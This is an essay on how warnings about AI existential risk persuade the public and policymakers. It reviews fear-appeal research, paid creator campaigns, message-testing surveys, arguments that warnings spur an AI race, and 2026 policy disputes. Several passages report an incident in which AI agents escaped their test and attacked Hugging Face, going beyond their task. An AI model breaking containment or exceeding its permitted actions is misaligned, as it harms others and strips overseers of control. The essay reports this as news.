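Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. About 3 per cent of the students who got only a booklet went for a vaccination, compared with about 28 per cent of those who also got a campus map and were asked to plan their visit. The more frightening booklets did not get more students to the clinic than the milder ones.

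The communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential theory of such results in 1992. In her account, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and whether it will affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge whether the remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who believe both act against the danger, while the rest get rid of their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever warned them.

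Later evidence supports the first half of this theory better than the second. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals. The appeals worked better when they included a remedy, but they had some effect even without one, and the team found no conditions in which frightening people reliably backfired.

Most of those papers were about dangers that a person can reduce alone, by giving up cigarettes or seeing a doctor, but nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligence alone. A listener has to believe that a law or treaty would work, that politicians would agree to it if enough people asked, and that one more phone call would help. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups doubted that a law or treaty would work, because they thought nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself. Most of them supported a binding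 international agreement, which would answer that doubt if they also thought China would keep to it.

### From elite institutions to YouTube

For about ten years, wealthy donors who feared AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Many of the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by April 2026 some groups had turned to the public and were paying popular video creators to reach it.

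Groups concerned about advanced AI pay established video creators because those creators reach far more people than the groups do themselves. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media scheme, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship supported about a dozen creators, including former climate campaigners and a woman who had made videos about novels. They had to devote 60 per cent of their output during the fellowship to AI's effects on society.

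The institute also bought conventional advertising. According to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, the institute's Protect What's Human campaign began in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million and concentrated on five American states. Two of the main advertisements show children on bicycles, a farmer, a carpenter and young parents, with almost no technology, and end by praising human hands and human intelligence.

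Opponents of regulation use the same methods. Build American AI, a non-profit connected to a political fund backed by technology investors, offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video, according to Huxiu's account of a *WIRED* investigation. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that creators first praised American AI while filming their family routines or productivity tips, and agencies later asked for videos about the danger of China taking the lead. Some creators refused. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concludes that companies or political groups probably paid more than 80 people on X to share articles that mostly favoured the industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and most of the posts did not mention any payment.

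Secret offers may come from the other side too. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube following, said in September 2026 that a lobbying group had offered her money to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. She said the group had already written the script and would not name its client, and that she turned the offer down. Because the client is unknown, her account isn't evidence against any particular organisation.

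### What a dollar buys

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch tried to work out whether donors get value for this money. He multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share that people typically watch. He then adjusted the result for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much he agreed with it. By this measure, good channels produced between 150 and 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar would buy about 10 minutes if spent on paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on YouTube advertising.

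Much of the difference comes from Abramovitch's adjustments. He estimated that Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, had cost about $1 million over ten years and attracted 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar. That is three or four times the rate for the alternatives. But Abramovitch counted each minute of Miles's audience 12 times, which alone raises the figure to about 380. He chose this weight because nearly everyone he asked about AI safety communicators thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of his videos. Another creator complained that Abramovitch had used the wrong viewing and cost figures for his work, and that the correct data raised his score from 18 to 389.

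Abramovitch worked with Manifund, which funds such videos, and he did not claim to have measured whether they persuaded anyone. A person can watch for a minute without changing their opinion. Even Green, whose channel took money from ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he took the people who feared it seriously.

### Jobs and children against extinction

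In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, weighting the answers by age, sex, region, education and 2024 vote. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

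Researchers can score such answers by subtracting the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages:

| Invented message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The scores always add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst message. They therefore measure how the four messages compare with each other, not whether any of them would persuade people. The extinction message's score of −40 means that people preferred the other messages, not that it put 40 people off.

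In the survey, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the wording. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

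Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could change its average a lot. A line about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better writing might also have raised the score for existential risk, so the survey is stronger evidence about these 18 messages than about other ways of describing the dangers.

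Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. Of their two colleagues, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and the other for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public, and the paper recommends a strategy as well as reporting a test. But they are worried about extinction themselves and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. The paper's result goes against that experience, which makes it harder to dismiss as wishful thinking.

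Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for this: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage most with things they can relate to their own lives. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that they affect how people respond to messages about AI. They also discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public even though nearly everyone in a full nuclear war might die. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people have a real event to picture.

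People in their focus groups also cared a great deal about losing their work to AI but seldom saw it as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In Witte's terms, they believed in the threat and had a remedy, but the remedy was private. A campaign message about jobs could therefore outperform every message it is compared with and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative.

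### Fearful and hopeful articles

For her Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna, who posted the results under her first name on a forum for effective altruists, tested how articles about AI risk affect people's opinions. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dwelt on the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to prevent them, and one moved from fear to hope.

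The fearful article raised people's sense of existential risk the most, and the hopeful one the least. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 per cent gave the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The lowest rating was only a third as common among these readers as in the control group. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

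She then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance, so the claim in the forum's automatic summary that hope creates greater support for regulation goes further than the data. People who felt more afraid were more likely to want regulation, but readers of the hopeful article had more confidence that it would work. Witte's theory, in which both the threat and the remedy matter, would predict this.

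The fearful article was the most effective at building support for a six-month pause in AI development, and hopeful feelings made people less likely to support one. Perhaps readers who had just learned about promising safety work saw less need to stop. If so, advocates would have to match their tone to the policy, because the optimism that makes regulation seem worthwhile may make a pause seem unnecessary. Both the hopeful and the fearful article slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about the subject in the next six months.

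Johanna points out several weaknesses in her study, including that she tested many things without firm hypotheses and was unsure which statistical methods to use. A reader of her post noted that she used only one article for each tone, so something other than its tone might have made the hopeful article more credible. But she assigned readers to the articles at random, which makes her study better evidence about what changes opinions than a survey in which people say what they find compelling.

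### Arguments and the replies to them

A campaign video can leave out opposing arguments, but in public debate an audience usually hears both sides. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested some of the standard arguments and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They asked people to estimate the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, showed them one argument, and asked again.

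The arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and give the systems enough ability to take control of the future. In the first round, each argument appeared with counterarguments beneath it, such as that AI might not tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it.

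The counterarguments probably explain much of the difference, but 40 people is a small group, and Grace and Young did not assign participants to the two rounds at random. People's answers were also unstable. They gave lower probabilities when they had to press a button for a range than when they could write a number. As a check, some participants saw an argument for danger that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. They rated it among the most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. So people may call a message compelling in a survey even if it hasn't changed their minds.

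The argument that experts are worried was the least effective, although advocates use it constantly. A reader plausibly suggested that it may have reassured participants, because the text gave 5 per cent as an example of the experts' estimates, while the participants' own estimates already averaged 24 per cent. A speaker who cites a survey of researchers to alarm an audience should first find out the audience's own estimate.

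On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

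Newcomers changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The audience was also unlike the general public, since they had chosen to attend a talk with that title on a weekday evening. Even before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in 2023.

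The comparison with AI Impacts is still suggestive, because objections came up in both cases. Soares could reply to them at Harvard, but in the online survey the counterarguments came last, and a reader of that study proposed adding an answer to each one. If the order matters that much, both studies show that whoever speaks last can easily sway a listener, which is a reason for caution about opinion changes measured minutes after a talk.

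### A side effect of doomsday articles

Frightening material can also weaken trust in the remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' opinions, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session, they gave another group, the "Doomsday" condition, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. They then compared the answers of 97 people before and after reading.

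These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this was overwhelming. They also had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor for confidence in testing was about 37, which they count as very strong evidence. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, the subject closest to an advocate's main concern.

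The loss of confidence in testing should worry people who want governments to test AI before its release, because readers who conclude that tests don't work may support a ban instead or decide that nothing can be done. But readers were asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. The result about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

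### A story about something that happened

In July and August 2026, Engagious ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, who listened to a script and turned a dial to show their reaction from moment to moment. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Together with the failure of the expert argument in AI Impacts' survey, this suggests that famous names persuade the public less than the signatories of open letters might hope.

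For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face. People who had thought the future dangers were guesswork now found them plausible. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for *The Day After*. The most effective script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the break-in, and only then described how AI might cause a catastrophe or threaten people on its own. It ended with specific remedies, including government tests, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch systems off in a crisis.

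People who used AI rejected the message that it was making people stupid, because they didn't feel any stupider. They responded better to the message that it was "dehumanizing". Some liberals doubted that government could enforce AI rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

Engagious did not publish the number of participants or their scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. In August, for example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm also tested an optimistic script, which did badly, though an AI enthusiast might have written a better one. The research suggests that a real incident persuades people whom famous names do not, but showing this would require a randomised comparison of scripts with and without the incident.

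The July groups also supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only those measures may not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone.

### Polls by groups with a cause

Many polls on AI come from organisations that want a particular answer. They can get it without making up data, by choosing the wording, the order of the questions and the answer options, and then publishing the results that help their case. Asking people whether they support a safety rule, without mentioning its drawbacks, will usually produce a large majority in favour. The same people might answer differently if the question said that the rule would delay a new medicine.

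*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws. Participants read statements by five public figures without knowing who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32 per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, while 31 per cent disagreed. Support was somewhat higher for Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress (38 per cent agreed and 18 per cent disagreed) and David Sacks's call to cut red tape (35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed).

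Removing the names was sensible, because people often judge a statement by who made it. But the statements differed in much more than their attitude to AI. Few people would object to moral discernment, but a moderate optimist could reject Andreessen's statement just for its claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. None of the five statements concerned extinction, so the survey did not measure how that fear would have compared.

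Toscano and Stone took complaints that their survey favoured the AI industry as a sign that the survey was not biased against the industry. That is weak evidence, because people angry about AI are the most likely to write comments. Another question asked whether AI was "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting". They reported that 71 per cent chose one of the two negative answers, but respondents could pick only one answer, even if they found AI both concerning and intriguing.

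Even the same wording gets very different results from different groups. Kestin and Soares note that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the Statement on AI Risk in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93 per cent of their own audience before the talk. Any one of these figures in a press release would be hard to interpret without knowing who answered and what other answers they could have given.

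### Why a losing message can still change minds

Extinction came last among Trippenbach's themes, yet Johanna's article about catastrophe increased support for regulation and a pause, and headlines about existential risk made Hoes and Gilardi's participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. These findings are compatible because they are about different outcomes:

| Outcome | A question that measures it | Where it was measured |
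|---|---|---|
| Relative appeal | Which of these messages is the most compelling? | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| Belief | How likely is a catastrophe? | Johanna; AI Impacts; Kestin and Soares |
| Policy support | Should the government do this? | Johanna; Engagious; Toscano and Stone |
| Salience | How important is this beside other issues? | The five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite |
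| Action | Did this person sign, telephone or turn up? | None of these tests |

The same person may find a message about her children more compelling than one about extinction, raise her estimate of the risk of extinction after reading an article, support a law to prevent it, and still vote on the price of food. In the five-country survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities also found that the most common reason people gave for disagreeing with the Statement on AI Risk was that other problems mattered more.

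Toscano and Stone's figures show that one message can appeal to people more than another without winning much more support for a policy. They asked whether companies should face major fines if their AI caused various kinds of harm. Seventy per cent said yes if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 per cent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Questions about children may move people more, but about as many people wanted fines when the AI went rogue.

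Action is the hardest outcome to predict from the others. Suppose one video persuades 30 out of 100 viewers that AI is dangerous and gets one of them to call a politician, while a second persuades 10 and gets three to call. The first would do better in a survey of beliefs, but a campaign that needs calls should use the second. A message that most people dislike can also be the best way to recruit a few committed volunteers. Researchers could test which messages lead to action by showing different ones to random groups, offering everyone a real petition, and checking a month later who had signed it and who still cared.

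Different messages also appeal to different audiences. In Trippenbach's survey, messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while those about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34. A campaign that looks only at the national average could drop a message that works for the people it needs to reach.

### Whether it is honest to lead with everyday harms

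An advocate whose greatest fear is extinction might talk about jobs and children instead because tests show that the public responds better to them. She is not lying if she believes what she says. Chatbots have harmed some young people, and Megan Garcia, who appears in the Future of Life Institute's campaign, has sued over the death of her 14-year-old son and testified to Congress on her own behalf. People in political alliances often want the same law for different reasons, and nobody expects them to begin every speech with their greatest worry.

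The difficulty is that listeners will assume a campaign is motivated by the harm it talks about. Imagine a group that opposes a new road because it dislikes cars, but campaigns about the owls in the road's path. The owls may be real and the argument sound. But if engineers move the road to spare the owls, the group will carry on, and supporters who cared only about owls may feel used. Similarly, if an AI company made its chatbot safe for teenagers, an advocate who feared extinction would still want limits on the company's next model. Parents who had joined her campaign would then discover that its aims were broader than they knew.

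Whether this is a serious deception depends largely on the policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to measures that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A parent has good reason to want all of these for children's sake alone. But a limit on the largest training runs would do little for a teenager whom an existing chatbot is harming, so asking for that limit in the teenager's name would be misleading, even if the story was true. The strategy may also fail. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that politicians might settle for parental controls or age limits, which could calm the public without making a catastrophe any less likely.

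The strategy also depends on a low opinion of the audience. Their paper says that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. The other tests give this little support. Ordinary readers changed their estimates after a single article, and Engagious's groups accepted the future dangers once they had heard about a real incident. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded a research group on AI risk, takes the opposite approach. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and finds that they usually want to hear more, though people who talk to strangers in bars are likely to be more receptive than most.

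An advocate can begin with jobs and still be open about extinction. Engagious's script does this by starting with problems people already recognise and then naming the possible catastrophe. A short advertisement has less room, but the organisation behind it can state its main concern on the page the advertisement links to, and a paid creator can say who paid. This wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks the advertisement itself should mention extinction, but it would let curious viewers find this information.

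None of these tests measured how people react when they learn what a campaign's sponsor fears most. A researcher could show everyone the same advertisement about children and tell a random half that the group behind it was founded to prevent human extinction. If support was about the same in both halves, advocates would lose their main practical reason for keeping quiet about the group's purpose. If support was much lower among those who were told, that would show the information mattered to people, and the public would have a stronger claim to be told.

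## Urgency in front of policymakers

Voters frightened by a warning that AI could kill everyone can leave the remedy to others, but a legislator has to choose a measure, defend its cost to the people who will pay for it, and often vote before the evidence is complete. A warning that persuades voters may do little to help her choose. If she learns only that superintelligence is near and will determine the future, she might reasonably conclude that her country should build it first.

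### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of American counties, cities and townships about six months before and about six months after ChatGPT's release. Across the 1,028 complete responses, 64 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI and 16 per cent did not. But 54 per cent did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and most thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

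Nearly half of the officials expected AI to reduce the number of local jobs by 2050. While 76 per cent supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income. Convincing officials that jobs are in danger does not by itself convince them to fund a particular response.

Officials' support for regulation rose between the two survey waves, while their expectations of AI's effects did not measurably change. Support may have risen because ChatGPT had made AI an issue that voters expected officials to deal with. The second wave ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, which was after the pause letter and both before and after the Statement on AI Risk, so its results can't show how much these warnings contributed. The questionnaire covered 17 possible effects of AI, but extinction was not among them.

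Newer evidence about legislators comes mostly from what they say and which bills they sponsor. This is a weaker guide to their beliefs than a survey, because a politician may sponsor a bill mainly to please voters. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly.

### How a warning can start a race

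A warning that AI could destroy humanity combines the claim that AI will be immensely powerful with the claim that its makers may fail to control it. A government that believes the first claim but doubts the second has a reason to develop AI quickly, since the technology would give it a decisive advantage and would be disastrous in a rival's hands.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of being in one. Developers who think they are in a race have an incentive to cut corners on safety, and governments that think so may be more likely to come into conflict. The two researchers wanted their colleagues to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. They were writing about the rhetoric of national advantage. People who make the backfire argument go further and claim that the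 rhetoric of extinction feeds that rhetoric.

Landau-Taylor (2025) makes that argument at length in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, starting with the AI companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, to which Thiel donated. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Leaders of the movement invited the laboratories to recruit at its conferences. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two of those leaders whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared, and that both found this entirely plausible.

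He expects the same result in Washington. If lobbyists persuade the American government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, he thinks the government will fund and organise the research for military purposes, as it has with every powerful technology for a century. The same researchers would then work in military laboratories.

"Every" is too strong, since President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 and the United States later joined a treaty that bans them. But the example is only somewhat reassuring, because the country had studied these weapons for about 25 years before giving them up and still had nuclear weapons to rely on.

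Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the government would be less competent to deal with AGI in 2032 than in 2027. Several defenders of the movement replied that they want time mainly for technical research, which accumulates even while governments decline. Others said that most policy organisations work on transparency, safety research and international agreements rather than trying to halt AI. One thought a government that began to care about AI could speed up safety work far more than capabilities, because companies already spend so much on capabilities. But some agreed with Landau-Taylor about the military danger, and one said this was why the movement had mostly avoided governments until a few years earlier.

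The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related complaint in March 2026 in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, but he thinks people who announced AGI was near gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His example is a dispute over military contracts. By his account, Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman, who accepted a contract full of loopholes. Marcus attributes Hegseth's aggressiveness only "perhaps in part" to the hype.

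Landau-Taylor's argument could hold even if every warning were accurate, but Marcus's depends on the warnings being exaggerated. Marcus thinks language models are too unreliable to deserve so much attention from governments, and he quotes his own draft from summer 2025, in which he could hardly find a field where they truly acted autonomously. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided an example of autonomous action, so officials now have a reason to take these systems seriously that does not depend on hype.

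### Whether governments would have raced anyway

The backfire argument is stronger for companies than for governments, because Landau-Taylor can name the investors and the meetings. Even so, Google was already building large neural networks by 2011, and a breakthrough in image recognition the next year set off a competition for researchers. Someone would probably have founded companies like DeepMind and OpenAI without help from people who feared AI, though perhaps later. The same people also trained and paid many of the researchers who now work on controlling AI. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so nobody knows whether the movement has made a catastrophe more or less likely overall.

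Governments had started to compete before advocates made much effort to reach them. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from a Washington defence think tank, counted more than a dozen national AI initiatives by April 2019. Its main point, similar to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's, is that belief in an arms race creates new dangers.

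Landau-Taylor could answer that fear of AI contributed indirectly. DeepMind relied on early money from people who feared AI, and its program AlphaGo beat the world's top player of the board game Go two months before China published its plan. Observers often say AlphaGo impressed Chinese officials. But those officials were reacting to a working program rather than to a warning about extinction. A historian with access to the papers behind the national plans could check whether anyone cited Bostrom or Yudkowsky, which would be better evidence than either side has now.

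President Trump's reasons also seem to come from elsewhere. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he regards AI as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. He could have reached both conclusions without hearing from anyone who feared extinction. Advocates may have strengthened his belief in AI's importance, but there is little evidence that they caused it. The military programme that Landau-Taylor predicted had not replaced the private laboratories by December 2026.

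### When AI becomes a security emergency

Scholars of international relations call one form of urgent talk "securitisation". As Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described it in 1998, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. The issue is securitised only if the audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

People on opposite sides of AI policy have presented it as an urgent national matter. Senator Bernie Sanders said in December 2026 that the country should treat AI development as a national emergency. The administration treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that this allows the administration to oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous. Sanders is worried about the survival of humanity and the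 administration about the position of the United States, so each can describe the other's policy as the threat.

In an emergency, it can look frivolous or disloyal to ask the usual questions about a bill: what it will cost, who will lose by it and whether a weaker rule would do. Officials may classify the evidence, and power tends to move from legislatures to presidents and ministers, who can be slow to give it back. Landau-Taylor objects to Yudkowsky's proposed ban partly on these grounds, because enforcing it would require worldwide surveillance of computers, and he expects the inspectors to keep asking for more power. He also thinks a sense of urgency makes people rush to do anything, even something that has failed before.

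Some emergencies are real, though, and a legislature that debates at its usual speed may act too late. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Legislators can reduce the conflict between speed and debate by writing emergency powers in advance, through ordinary debate, and saying exactly when an official may use them.

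### The calls to slow down in 2026

When Amodei published the Treebeard essay in June, he was already asking for specific rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and a week later employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter. Coxon resigned in early September.

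On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the Hugging Face agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

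His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him.

Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which replied that the proposal was an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had worried about this kind of exchange. Amodei's condition may have been necessary to win support in Washington, but it gave Beijing a reason to see a safety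 proposal as an attempt to compete with China.

Trump rejected the plan within two days. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, and called those who wanted to slow it down a negative force, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). A week later he mocked people who said "we'll all be dead" and promised that robots would not attack anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Vance suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors. The Dossier newsletter reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attacked effective altruism by name.

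Some people who favour regulation were unhappy too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he did not want the industry to police itself, least of all led by the company that was winning.

On 29 September Amodei, Altman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called this approach "self-policing". The accord contains a weak version of Amodei's proposal for outside scrutiny and leaves out the slowdown.

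The appeals continued after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation. He objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, including government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

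In the first week of December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Landau-Taylor's doubts about delay apply less here, because Congress could draft a bill in a year even if American institutions didn't improve first.

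### "Doomer" as a lobbying label

The industry's political committees had been attacking "doomers" for months by the time Amodei published his September essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, who had left the White House and started his own political fund, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei complained that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of "doomerism".

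Lobbyists can use the "doomer" label to discredit a bill without discussing its clauses. The Dossier attacks the September campaign by grouping Coxon, Amodei and Altman together as doomers or their allies and linking them to a donor to Kamala Harris, a "U.N. for AI" and a second Paris climate agreement. A conservative reader learns which side to take on outside evaluators but not what the evaluators would do. The label also hides the disagreement between Amodei, who opposes a pause, and the people who want to stop him from building more powerful models.

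In October, Trump announced that official documents would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", which he considers inaccurate, and would call the technology "Super Intelligence". On 28 November he said the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new name mandatory. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026) quotes several conservatives who objected that no agency could dictate what people call it. Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence, while Trump uses nearly the same word as praise. Trump accepts that AI will be powerful but dismisses the danger, as the backfire argument would predict, although he could have picked up the word from AI companies.

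### How far opinion has divided by party

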